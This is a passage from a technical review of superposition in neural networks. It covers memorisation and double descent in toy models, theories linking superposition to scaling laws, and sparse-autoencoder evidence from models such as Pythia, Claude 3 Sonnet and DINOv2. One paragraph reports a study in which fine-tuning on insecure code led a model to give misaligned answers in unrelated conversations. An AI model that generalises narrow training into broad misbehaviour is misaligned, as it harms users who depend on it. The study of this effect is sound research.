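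The peak was small, with a test loss of about 1.01. Adam Jermyn reproduced the three regimes in a comment published with the paper, but his networks reached test losses as high as 5,000. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could explain the difference. In the original experiments, stronger weight decay shrank the peak and eventually removed it, while longer training made it larger. Similar peaks appeared in wider networks, where training was more reliable, so they are not limited to two dimensions.

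Jermyn also found that changing p moved the threshold at which networks start to learn features, while changing the weight decay did not. In two dimensions, networks switched to learning features when each feature had occurred about ten times in the dataset. Marius Hobbhahn's replication in *More findings on memorization and double descent* fits this rule. He used 1,000 features that were each ten times as common, and the peak came at a dataset ten times smaller. He also found double descent in a network with separate input and output weights and a ReLU between them, and in one trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting words.

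Memorised examples and general features can coexist. Jermyn trained a network on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times. The network stored that example alongside four features, in place of a fifth. When more than five examples were repeated, it stored five of them and no features. The repetition needed can be estimated for a dataset of T examples and n features, each active with probability p. Learning a feature helps on the Tp examples that contain it, while memorising an example that appears R times helps with its np active features each time. The two benefits are roughly equal when R = T/n, regardless of p. In Jermyn's results, the number of repeats needed was proportional to T/n when T/n was large, at about 0.4T/n, but smaller datasets needed more repeats.

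### A later correction

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) revised the account of medium-sized datasets. Henighan and colleagues had been unable to interpret networks trained on these datasets and worried that they were not using linear features at all. By trying different learning rates, the team found that the networks were hard to interpret partly because they had been poorly trained. Above about 1,000 examples, where many examples share features, better-trained networks memorised clusters of related examples instead of single ones. Memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, where the lowest-loss solution changed abruptly to general features. The original networks had begun to learn features at only about 10,000 examples.

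Jermyn's rule of ten occurrences therefore describes when ordinary training finds the features, long before they become the best way to fit the training data. The location of the test-loss peak also depends on the training procedure. The team presented these findings as preliminary.

### Memorisation in larger networks

Testing the idea in larger networks is in one way easier than testing for superposed features, because the training examples are known. In another comment on the paper, Olah examined a network with 512 hidden neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. For each image, he looked for the direction in activation space that belonged most exclusively to that image, and computed its capacity. A few images, mostly odd-looking digits, scored almost 100 times higher than typical ones. The network may have memorised these images.

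Hobbhahn reproduced this result in *More findings on maximal data dimension*, but found that the scores hardly changed between the start and end of training. Even a network with random weights ranked the images in much the same order. An untrained network can't have memorised any images, so a high score may show only that an image is unusual.

Image generators provide a closer parallel. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) examined how the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4 responds to small changes in its input. Near a memorised image, the output changed almost entirely in the direction of that image. Elsewhere, the changes reflected more general structure in the data. This resembles an example stored as a feature, though it doesn't show that the stored images outnumber the dimensions. The crossover also depends on training time. In *The Physics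 of Data and Tasks* (2025), image generators learned general structure first and began copying training images later, after a delay roughly proportional to dataset size.

For language models, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimated how much information a dataset contains and how much a model can store. Double descent began when the dataset's information exceeded the model's capacity. In the toy model, the change also happens when the model can no longer memorise everything, but the study did not measure directions inside the network, so other explanations fit its result equally well. Double descent is also rare in ordinary studies of how language models improve with size. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be because standard training practices, such as stopping early, suppress it, much as weight decay and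 shorter training did in the toy model.

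## Theories for many features, and the link to scaling laws

Theories of large toy models use averages instead of exact shapes because a network with 10,000 features has about 50 million pairs of features, too many to list every overlap as one can for a pentagon. Reading one feature also picks up small contributions from many others. The theories predict how many features a network represents and how its loss falls as its width grows. This links superposition to scaling laws, which describe how the errors of language models fall regularly as the models grow.

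### Three numbers instead of a weight matrix

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) studied the ReLU output model with equal features and separate encoding and decoding matrices. The product of the two matrices is an n × n matrix M, whose entry Mᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in output i. In trained networks with up to 8,192 features, M became more uniform as n grew. The diagonal entries were nearly equal, as were the biases, which were slightly negative, and the other entries looked like noise around zero. In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the diagonal entries were 1.29 ± 0.01 and the biases −0.18 ± 0.01.

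The interference on an output is a sum over the other features. By the central limit theorem, such a sum is close to a normal distribution if no few terms dominate it. To check this, the researchers computed for each row

Λ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ |Mᵢⱼ|³ / (Σⱼ≠ᵢ Mᵢⱼ²)^(3/2)

For an antipodal pair, Λ is 1, because a single overlap supplies all the interference. If all the overlaps have the same size, Λ is about 1/√n, or 0.011 for 8,192 features. In the trained networks, the largest Λ of any row fell towards zero as n grew, so the small blocks at right angles had given way to interference spread over many features. (Many features must also be active at once, since a sum of one or two terms is not close to normal.)

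Each output then has the form ReLU(a(xᵢ + ν) + b), where ν is normal noise with variance σ². Only a, b and σ affect the loss. The network can choose a and b freely, but its width limits σ:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature. The second is the smallest possible average, over all features, of a feature's total squared overlap with the others. This minimum follows from the same argument as the Welch bound. Reaching the limit requires M to be symmetric, so in this theory giving the decoder its own matrix does not help.

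If only these three numbers matter, hand-made weights that give the same three numbers should do as well as trained ones. Cowsik and colleagues built such weights from a Hadamard matrix, a square grid of +1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles to each other. They kept m of the n rows and used the shortened columns, rescaled to length 1, as feature directions. The resulting table of inner products is patterned like a Persian rug, while the trained table looks like noise, but the two networks had essentially the same loss. Someone studying the hand-made network's individual weights would therefore find a lot of structure that has no effect on how well it works.

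In a very narrow network the loss per feature is about p/3, which is what the network would get by always outputting zero. Once m/n is well above p, the loss is of order

p²n/m

up to a logarithmic factor. Cowsik and colleagues prove that, with this noise, no other function applied separately to each reading can do better than this order. Even a decoder that knew which features were active would have to estimate their values from noisy readings. They conclude that new activation functions can improve sparse autoencoders only slightly, and that accurate feature values require a decoder that does more than one such step. Compressed sensing shows that joint decoding can avoid the error altogether.

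### Bounds for every possible set of weights

Cowsik and colleagues observed the uniformity of M in trained networks and then built their theory on it. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds that hold for every choice of W, without assuming this uniformity. However, the bounds are for a less familiar network, which has no biases and uses an odd power, t^q, such as the cube, as its activation function. Its feature values are spread symmetrically around zero.

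They ask how far the best network can reduce the total squared error below that of always outputting zero. Without overlapping directions, the reduction is at most of order pm, because each of m features saves an amount of order p. A linear network does no better. With overlap, and n larger than m^q, the largest possible reduction lies between the orders

min(p·m^q, m·p^(1/q)) and min(p·m^q, m)

The limit of m needs a condition on the feature values, which a normal distribution meets.

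If p is below m^(−q), the two bounds agree on p·m^q, as if m^q features each had their own dimension. With the cube, for example, an overlap of 1/√m becomes m^(−3/2), whose square is m⁻³. Summing this over m³ features gives about 1, which is comparable to one feature's own signal. Ten dimensions could therefore represent around 1,000 sufficiently rare features, ignoring constant factors.

For more common features, the bounds leave a gap. With q = 3, m = 100 and p = 0.001, the reduction is of order 0.1 without overlap and somewhere between 10 and 100 with it. Numerical tests with 10 and 15 dimensions matched the theory for very rare features but did not settle the case of more common ones. The proof of the lower bound also uses directions built from finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that training would produce such structured directions. Their result therefore shows how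 much this network could gain from superposition, but not how much a trained one does gain. A cube also removes interference differently from a ReLU with a bias.

### Representing some features or all of them

The solution of Cowsik and colleagues treats all features alike at every width, but Guo and colleagues found that narrow networks do not. Their models had 10,000 equal features, with an average of E = np = 50 active at once and active values spread evenly between 0 and 2. In narrow networks, some features had directions of substantial length and the rest had directions of almost zero length, while in wide networks all 10,000 directions had nearly the same length.

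To explain this, they suppose that the network represents r of the n features, all with the same length and bias, and drops the others. They treat the interference on each reading as normal noise with mean zero and variance

(4/3) · k · (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

Here k is the number of represented features that are active, 4/3 is the average square of an active value, and the last factor is the average squared overlap at the Welch bound. When r is much larger than m, the variance is about 4k/(3m).

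A dropped feature adds about 4p/3 to the total loss. A represented one adds about

(2/3) · p² · (r/m) · log(1/p)

The logarithm comes from the bias, which has to be roughly √(2 log(1/p)) standard deviations below zero to cut off all but the rarest noise on the many inactive features. As in the pentagon, longer directions can only partly make up for the signal that the bias removes.

The network then has to choose r. Representing one more feature avoids the loss from dropping it but adds interference to all the others. For these feature values, the total is lowest when

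r = n · m/m*, with m* = E log(n/E)

until r reaches n. For n = 10,000 and E = 50, the critical width m* is 50 × 5.3, or about 265. At that width, a represented feature still has only half the error of a dropped one. The network cannot profitably represent more features at smaller widths because of the extra interference.

Well below the critical width, the loss averaged over all the features is about (4/3) × 50/10,000 = 0.0067, hardly lower than if the network represented nothing. Well above it, the loss is about 0.88/m, where m is the number of dimensions, so 1,000 dimensions give a loss of about 0.00088. Doubling the number of active features doubles the loss in narrow networks and roughly quadruples it in wide ones.

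In small networks, a feature's capacity could jump when one arrangement replaced another. Here the share of represented features rises smoothly to 1, so Guo and colleagues call the transition continuous. Their formulas for the loss under partial and full representation also have the same value and slope at m*.

Trained networks with at least 350 dimensions represented every feature. A numerical version of the theory tracked both the number of represented features and the loss, though it slightly overestimated the loss of wide networks. Training had skewed the interference in these networks so that large positive values, which get past the ReLU, were rarer than in a normal distribution.

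The constant in the formula for m* is less reliable. For other distributions of feature values, the formula predicts that the critical width grows as the values become more varied, but in trained networks it shrank. The figure of 265 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate. The formula has the same form as the one for the width that compressed sensing needs, but m* is the width at which representing every feature becomes worthwhile with a one-step decoder.

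Features in natural data are not equally common. When Guo and colleagues made feature probabilities fall with rank, the critical width rose and the loss fell, because common features took up more of the space and received less interference. The theory is limited when probabilities fall much faster than 1/i, where i is the rank, because the lengths of the directions then shrink gradually, with no clear division between represented and dropped features.

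### Weak and strong superposition

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) asked how fast the loss falls with width when some features are more common than others. They used the same kind of network, usually with one feature active on average.

To compare different amounts of superposition on the same data, Liu and colleagues varied the weight decay used in training. Positive weight decay shrinks every feature direction a little at each step, so directions that do little to reduce the loss disappear. Negative weight decay, as they used it, pushes the length of every direction towards 1. With moderate positive weight decay, the networks represented roughly the m most common features, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. With negative weight decay, the networks represented all n features, which is strong superposition.

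Under weak superposition, almost all the loss comes from dropped features:

L ≈ (4/3) · Σᵢ>ₘ pᵢ

If the probabilities are proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1 and n much larger than m, the sum is proportional to 1/m^(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the probabilities do.

Under strong superposition, nothing is dropped and the loss comes from interference. The average squared overlap between n directions in m dimensions is close to 1/m when n is much larger than m. Squared error depends on squared overlaps, so the loss also falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. Liu and colleagues tested this with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 when the probabilities fell exponentially with rank, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they fell as 1/i^1.2, and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell in a straight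 line. (Superposition also brought the exponent for training time close to 1 in the experiments described earlier, but that is a separate result.)

For very steep distributions, with α above about 1.5, the exponent was close to 2(α − 1) instead of 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that about m²/2 features can have uniformly small overlaps, as in an equiangular tight frame, while rarer ones overlap more. The total probability of the features beyond rank m²/2 is proportional to 1/m^(2(α−1)).

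This explains where the number comes from but not why it determines the result. If one part of the loss falls as 1/m and another falls faster, the slower part should eventually dominate. But for steep distributions, the exponent stayed above 1, though below 2(α − 1), even in networks wide enough to give all n features small overlaps. Liu and colleagues present the rule as an observation and say that a proper explanation requires solving the model.

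Another weakness is that negative weight decay forces the network into strong superposition, and language models are not trained with it. Later work by Guo and colleagues partly answers this, since their networks learned to represent all the features without weight decay. Their formula gives a critical width of only about 9 for 10,240 equally probable features with one active on average. Unequal probabilities would raise this width, but most of the widths Liu and colleagues tested were many times larger.

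### The test on language models

To apply the theory to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A language model's last step, the language-model head, multiplies its final activation vector by a matrix with one row per token to produce a score for each possible next token. The vocabularies contain more than 50,000 tokens, while the vectors have at most several thousand dimensions, so the rows must overlap.

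They made three kinds of measurement on four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with sizes from about 70 million to 72 billion parameters.

Every token's output row had a length clearly above zero, so Liu and colleagues concluded that the models are in strong superposition. After they rescaled the rows to length 1, the average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but they did not fit a line because the data were so noisy.

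They measured token frequencies by counting a million tokens for each pairing of four text collections with the four families' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Frequency was roughly proportional to 1/i, so α was close to 1, well inside the range where the toy model gives a 1/m law. Under weak superposition, by contrast, widening a model with 50,000 tokens from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would only reduce the total frequency of dropped tokens from 34% to 28%.

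**Loss.** They measured how well each model predicted the next token in the four text collections, and fitted

L = C/m^(α_m) + constant

with one C and one exponent for all the models, and a separate constant for each pairing of family and text collection. The constants are needed because text is partly unpredictable, so the loss would not reach zero even in an infinitely wide model. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

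The measurements of the output rows are weaker evidence than they may seem. A row of nonzero length gives a token a direction, but doesn't show that the token can be recovered, which the definition of superposition also requires. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and no arrangement of so many rows can have a much lower average. The measurement therefore shows that the rows are spread out fairly evenly. It provides little evidence about features inside the model, and Shi and colleagues also note that the scaling evidence concerns only the language-model head.

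The step from overlaps to loss also needs assumptions. Language models are trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error, and cross-entropy penalises low probabilities for the correct token. Liu and colleagues assume that the final activation vector points exactly along the correct token's row, so that errors come only from overlap with other rows. If the overlaps are small and the rows' lengths don't change with width, the part of the loss that depends on width is proportional to the squared overlaps. This assumption about the activation vector leaves out much of the difficulty in a real model, which is working out which token should come next.

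The largest problem is that wider models in these families are usually also deeper and have many more parameters. The number of parameters N grew roughly as m^2.51, where m is the width, so an exponent of 0.91 in width corresponds to about 0.36 in N. A theory in which width has no special role could therefore fit the same losses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer layers add a loss that depends on depth. They suggest that model designers roughly balance depth against width, so that the depth and width parts of the loss fall at a similar rate, but they did not measure the two parts separately.

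### Other explanations of scaling laws

Researchers had already proposed several explanations of scaling laws that do not involve superposition. In one group of theories, a network approximates a smooth function on the surface that its data occupy, and a larger network can approximate it in finer detail. The scaling exponent depends on the structure of the data. In another group, which includes the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful. The loss comes from the skills it has not learned, and it is given by the same sum as in weak superposition.

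Liu and colleagues argue that their theory suits language models better because its exponent hardly depends on the data. This is an advantage if the exponent in width is close to 1. But the token counts don't rule out the skill theories, since nobody has shown that skills are distributed like tokens. If the number of skills learned were proportional to N, skill frequencies proportional to 1/i^1.36 would give the observed exponent of 0.36. The 1.36 would be an assumption chosen to fit the losses, whereas the superposition theory gives an exponent near 1 without any adjustment.

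Another explanation, which does not rely on superposition, also predicts the 1/m law. If many parts of a network perform the same task with independent errors, averaging their outputs divides the squared error by their number. Liu and colleagues think this applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need, which would exclude language models that are too narrow for all their features. Training language models that differ only in width would test the 1/m law more directly, and changing how much features overlap at a fixed width would help identify its cause.

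Work from 2026 has extended the theory more than it has tested it against these rivals. Guo and colleagues cite two further papers, both with authors from the same group, as support for inverse width scaling in language models. They also describe Sarkar and Deka's study of distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger model's outputs. When the students were narrower than a critical width proportional to E log(n/E), their loss levelled off at a floor, which Sarkar and Deka attribute to dropped features. This supports the idea of a transition between partial and full representation but does not test whether the loss of wider models falls as 1/m.

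## Evidence from trained language and vision models

To show that a trained network uses superposition, researchers have to establish three things about a layer: a decoder can recover more features from it than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and the network uses the features. They test the third by changing a feature and checking whether the output changes as the feature's meaning predicts. The definition of superposition doesn't require that the network use the features, but without this test, researchers might be reading features that the network ignores. Even in networks with random weights, a linear map can read many properties of the input.

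The number of features a network represents is the hardest part to establish, because counting them requires a list of features and a test of how accurately one decoder recovers each of them. Shi and colleagues found no such count for any of the trained networks they surveyed. The word-sense directions of Arora and colleagues and the overlapping token rows in language models' output layers suggest superposition, but neither shows what the layers between input and output represent.

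### Probing a few neurons at a time

To find which neurons carry a property, sparse probing limits a linear probe to a few of a layer's neurons and then reduces that number. An ordinary linear probe reads the property from all of the layer's neurons, so it can't show which ones carry it. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) applied sparse probing to more than 100 yes/no properties in the Pythia family of language models.

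According to the summary by Shi and colleagues, single neurons in the middle layers detected contexts such as French text or program code. Removing one neuron that detected French raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. The smaller model clearly used its French neuron, but a neuron that detects one thing is not evidence of superposition.

In the early layers, by contrast, individual neurons could tell a compound word such as "social security" from other word pairs that share one of its parts, such as "national security", but they also responded to unrelated word sequences. Summing the activations of three neurons separated one compound almost perfectly from everything else. We would expect this from superposition, because if each neuron responds to the compound and to a different set of unrelated phrases, only the compound activates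 all three.

Gurnee and colleagues interpreted this as superposition but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. The neurons might instead detect finer features that happen to occur together in the target phrase. The study provides evidence that features share neurons in early layers and that the model uses features in middle layers, but it does not provide both kinds of evidence for the same features.

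### Dictionaries larger than the layer

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for directions without listing properties first. Bricken and colleagues applied them to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One of its neurons responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features, and concentrated on one with 4,096.

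Many of these features were much more specific than the neurons. Some responded to Arabic script, for example, and others to DNA sequences. The autoencoder was given only the activations, so the researchers could use each feature's effect on the model's predictions as a separate check. In several detailed cases, the effect fitted the feature's meaning, and no single neuron matched the feature. This is good evidence that the model uses directions other than its neuron axes. The 4,096 directions must overlap because they lie in 512 dimensions, but the researchers chose how many directions to use.

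They also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which removes superposition, and the neurons still had several meanings. A small example shows why. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next token. The model has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron detects only A, the model predicts perfectly when the neuron is on and has to guess among three tokens when it is off, so the average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron detects A or B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore weak evidence of superposition, even in a language model.

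Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, showed that the method also works on a large commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on its residual stream, halfway through the model:

| Features in the dictionary | Share never active in 10 million tokens | Remaining features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
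| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

In each case, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to images although the autoencoders had seen only text. Fixing selected features at high values changed the model's output in ways that matched their meanings. This shows that the model uses the selected features, but not that it uses the others. Shi and colleagues point out that the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention by hand and presented successful examples.

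Anthropic has not published the model's width, but it is certainly far below 11.7 million. However, a dictionary's size is no guide to how many features a model has, because the number of active features keeps growing with the dictionary. The growth may come from rarer concepts, which Templeton and colleagues found needed larger dictionaries, but a larger dictionary can also divide one feature into many. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from only two clusters and found that a random dictionary of 1,000 entries achieved a better training score than the best dictionary of two.

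### Stronger tests of use

Later work gives better evidence that models use these features, because it compares interventions on chosen features with control interventions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025) on a classifier that had learned to use a person's gender to predict their profession. A human annotator read descriptions of the 67 dictionary features that affected the classifier's output in Pythia-70M and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%, while removing 55 random features left it at 24%. In Gemma-2-2B, accuracy rose from 18% to 50%, and removing random features again gave no improvement.

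A 2026 study of a "global workspace" in language models, led by Gurnee, found directions without training an autoencoder. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculated which change to the activations would most increase the model's chance of producing that token, now or later in the text. This gives more directions than the layer has dimensions, so they must overlap. The researchers then took the vector for a concept and isolated the part that a few of these directions could describe. With 16 directions, this part typically contained 6–7% of the vector's variance. Yet when they swapped it for the corresponding part of another concept's vector, the second concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the remainder instead, the second concept appeared there in 5% of trials.

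This is some of the strongest evidence that a language model uses sparse combinations of overlapping directions. It does not show how many such directions the model uses, because the vocabulary determined their number and the researchers did not test whether a decoder could recover a value for each one. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment, which used proprietary models.

Another 2026 study, by Minegishi and colleagues, tested whether overlap between features affects behaviour. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The researchers argued that strengthening one feature also strengthens others with overlapping directions. In Gemma-2 2B, removing the half of the training data closest to toxic features reduced the number of misaligned answers from 87 to 57, more than removing random examples did. This result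 is consistent with interference between features, but it does not necessarily mean that the model has too few dimensions. Related features can also have similar directions because they occur together, as in the word networks of Prieto and colleagues.

### Convolutional networks

The first examples of polysemantic neurons in the Circuits work came from InceptionV1. The most informative case is a car detector whose signal goes to several dog neurons in the next layer. The network takes a feature that had its own neuron and spreads it across neurons that have other uses. This establishes that features can share neurons, but Olah and colleagues did not measure how many features the layer held or how well a decoder could recover them.

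A later dictionary study by Fel and colleagues (2026), summarised by Shi and colleagues, covered InceptionV1, the vision transformer DINOv3 and the image generator SDXL. Its dictionaries could assign a concept a small block of dimensions instead of a single direction. These blocks described the activations more compactly than single directions did, and the researchers could steer generated images by moving within a block. If this is right, an ordinary dictionary may split one concept across several directions and so overcount features. The blocks could still overlap, so the result does not rule out superposition.

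Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, tried to suppress interference in small convolutional networks and see what happened to their accuracy. They inserted a function called SoLU, which multiplies each channel's activation by its softmax weight:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

SoLU favours the strongest channels. If one channel has value 4 and another has value 1, SoLU increases the ratio between them from 4 to about 80. The researchers added a normalisation step after SoLU.

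Accuracy on small photographs fell by nearly 50% in networks built from the MobileNetV2 and V3 designs, but by only about 1% in ConvNeXt, a newer design. Hollard and colleagues conclude that the MobileNet designs depend on interference and ConvNeXt does not. Replacing MobileNet's normalisation method with ConvNeXt's reduced the drop to 17%, so normalisation explained part of the difference.

However, SoLU penalises any code that spreads information over many channels, whether or not the features overlap. For example, it would damage the rotated code with two perpendicular features, which is not in superposition. The researchers' measure of overlap has a similar weakness, because it compares the activation maps of channels rather than the directions of known features. The experiment therefore shows that some small networks need many channels to be active together, but it provides little evidence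 about whether they have more features than dimensions.

### Vision transformers

*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes a dictionary of 32,000 features for a 768-dimensional layer of DINOv2, or about 42 features per dimension. The dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance with only eight features active for each image patch. Most features were spread across many neurons.

The study also examined which DINOv2 features are useful for different tasks. For recognising objects, some of the most useful features were active everywhere in the image except on the object. For estimating depth, the useful features fell into three groups, matching cues that people use to judge distance with one eye. But DINOv2 learned without labels, and the researchers measured the features' usefulness with linear readouts added after training. The results show that these readouts can use the features, but do not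 show that DINOv2 itself uses them.

The dictionary's features were less evenly spread than in the simplest picture of superposition, where sparse features spread out as evenly as possible. Some formed the task-related clusters already mentioned, and others formed pairs with opposite directions that seemed to represent two ends of one scale. Counting such a pair as two features would overstate the total.

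The researchers suggest an alternative, the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, based on how attention works. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, and the model adds up the outputs of its heads. A patch might then be represented as close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. Under this hypothesis, a concept is a region around a typical example, and going further in its direction doesn't necessarily mean more of the concept. The researchers have only indirect evidence for this so far.

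On present evidence, differences in method could explain most of the apparent differences between superposition in vision models and in language models. Both kinds of model have clusters of related features, opposite pairs, features that are active much of the time, and concepts that take up more than one dimension, such as days of the week in language models. They also use the same kind of attention. The dictionaries are hard to compare because the one for DINOv2 allowed eight active features per patch, while those for language models often allow a hundred or more per token. The DINOv2 autoencoder also had to build every direction from averages of real activations, which can make directions more alike if the activations have a large component in common.

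### Interpretable directions without superposition

The main objection to the dictionary evidence is that a large dictionary can find meaningful directions in a layer whose underlying features don't overlap. Suppose a layer has 20 neurons, one for each of ten colours and ten shapes, and each input is one coloured shape. A dictionary with 100 entries can give every combination its own direction. It then describes a red triangle with one active entry of value √2 ≈ 1.41 instead of two entries of value 1, which lowers the sparsity penalty. All 100 directions would be interpretable, and swapping one for another would change the shape the network outputs. They would also overlap, since "red triangle" and "red square" have a cosine of 0.5. The layer meets the formal definition of superposition if a researcher lists the 100 combinations as its features, but not if the list contains only the 20 individual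 colours and shapes.

Dictionaries learned from real models seem to contain many combinations of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second autoencoder had 2,304 entries, with about four active for each direction, and explained 55% of the variance.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a further objection by testing how well dictionaries score when training can hardly change them. They tested several kinds of autoencoder, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features for 2,304 dimensions. In one control, the feature directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. In a third, the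 encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active, stayed random.

The table gives results for one type of autoencoder with about 160 active features per token. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature detects a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. The editing test transfers features from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". After a good edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in, but still outputs French as the language spoken there.

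| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In another test, a language model described each feature and then predicted from the description when the feature would be active. The predictions were 90% accurate for the trained dictionary and 88% for the one kept near its random start. With the random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 70%.

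Across models, layers and controls, trained dictionaries had a statistically significant advantage in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But the differences were often small, so a high score on these tests is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a given concept by chance.

The control with the best scores is also less random than it sounds. A direction that moves as far as allowed towards a feature becomes 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times the feature's direction. Its cosine with the feature is then 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a typical random direction in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given feature's exact direction, but partial alignment may be enough to score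 well. The dictionary with fixed directions is a cleaner control, and it did much worse at editing. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, and a score of 0.56 is a small effect.

They also tested recovery directly, on artificial data with 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active features. When all features were equally common, one type of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions. Another type, which allows exactly k active features on each input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, that type found 43% and the other types found 7–9%, nearly all of them common features. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee recovery, but this test was unusually hard because k ln(n/k)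 was about 101, roughly equal to the number of dimensions. For Gemma-2-2B, the earlier figure of about 1,000 was less than half of the model's 2,304 dimensions.

Researchers have done less testing of this kind on vision models. The same researchers compared trained and random dictionaries for the image model CLIP by looking at the images that activated rare features. Some trained features in two of the four layers had clearer meanings, but many in the other two were ambiguous.

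### Which controls answer the objection

Training dictionaries on a network with random weights helps test whether dictionary features reflect what a trained network has learned. Shi and colleagues report such a comparison by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used transformers trained on chess moves because the true state of the board is known. The best dictionaries for the trained transformers scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board, while those for a transformer with random weights scored 0.01. Dictionary features can therefore reflect what a network has learned. However, linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, so the dictionaries missed information about the board that the activations contained.

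Interventions can also distinguish learned directions from random ones if the task is specific enough. Makelov and colleagues studied sentences in which GPT-2 small must identify which of two people received something. They tested whether changing a few dictionary features had the same effect as changing the names in the sentence. Dictionaries with random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Together with the profession experiment, this is good evidence that some learned features correspond to things the model uses. The evidence covers only a few tasks, and in each the researchers already knew what to look for.

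Independent training runs provide another check. Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 features on GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, from different random starts. For 94% of the features in the first dictionary, the second contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. Directions that stayed within the 0.8 limit could hardly match this closely, because even two that moved as far as possible towards the same feature would have a cosine of only about 0.6² = 0.36. Training must therefore have moved most of these directions a long way, to positions determined by the model's activations.

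That gives almost four reproducible directions per dimension, close to the count that superposition predicts. But Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that other dictionaries are less reproducible. Several features in the first dictionary may also match the same feature in the second. Reproducibility also doesn't distinguish basic features from combinations, since two runs could learn the same "red triangle" feature.

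## Measuring superposition, and its part in adversarial examples

Nobody has a full count of the features in any trained network, so researchers compare networks using simpler measures of superposition. Different measures can give different results for the same network. This complicates the debate over whether superposition makes networks easy to fool, because the studies for and against that claim measured superposition differently.

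### Five measures applied to one code

Suppose four independent, equally rare features share two dimensions, with these directions:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1, 0), w₃ = (0, 1), w₄ = (0, −0.4)

They form two antipodal pairs, but the fourth direction is short.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions per feature | m/‖W‖²_F = 2/3.16 | 0.63 |
| Share of directions longer than 1/2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
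| Participation ratio | (Σ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σ‖wᵢ‖⁴ = 9.99/3.03 | 3.3 features |
| Recoverable features per dimension | 4/2 with a ReLU decoder, 0/2 with a linear one | 2 or 0 |
| Entropy-based count | explained below | 3.8 features |

The first three measures use only the lengths of the directions, so they would give the same results if all four directions pointed the same way. No decoder could then tell the features apart. The measures are still useful in the toy models because training rarely produces such a code.

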